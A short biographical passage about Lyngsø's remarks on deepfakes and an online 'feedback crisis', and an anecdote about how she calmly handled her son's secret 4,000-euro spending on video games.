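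Lyngsø sometimes warns about technology. At a British Chamber of Commerce event in Luxembourg, she spoke mainly about exciting advances but pointed out that deepfakes can lead to scams and fake news. In an interview with FORA Magazine, she described a "feedback crisis" in which people search the internet and find only what they already thought to look for, while the people who could tell them something else have gone silent. She was talking about search engines and evening schools, but an AI butler that knows its owner's preferences could have the same fault.

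Lyngsø and Nielsen still share at least one habit. When Lyngsø found out that her son had secretly spent 4,000 euros on PlayStation games over three years, she kept calm by saying "Interesting. Exciting!", which is almost exactly what Nielsen told the housing organisations to say when something annoys them. Lyngsø then explored Fortnite to find out what her son saw in it, rented out his room to cover the cost, and told him to get a job.
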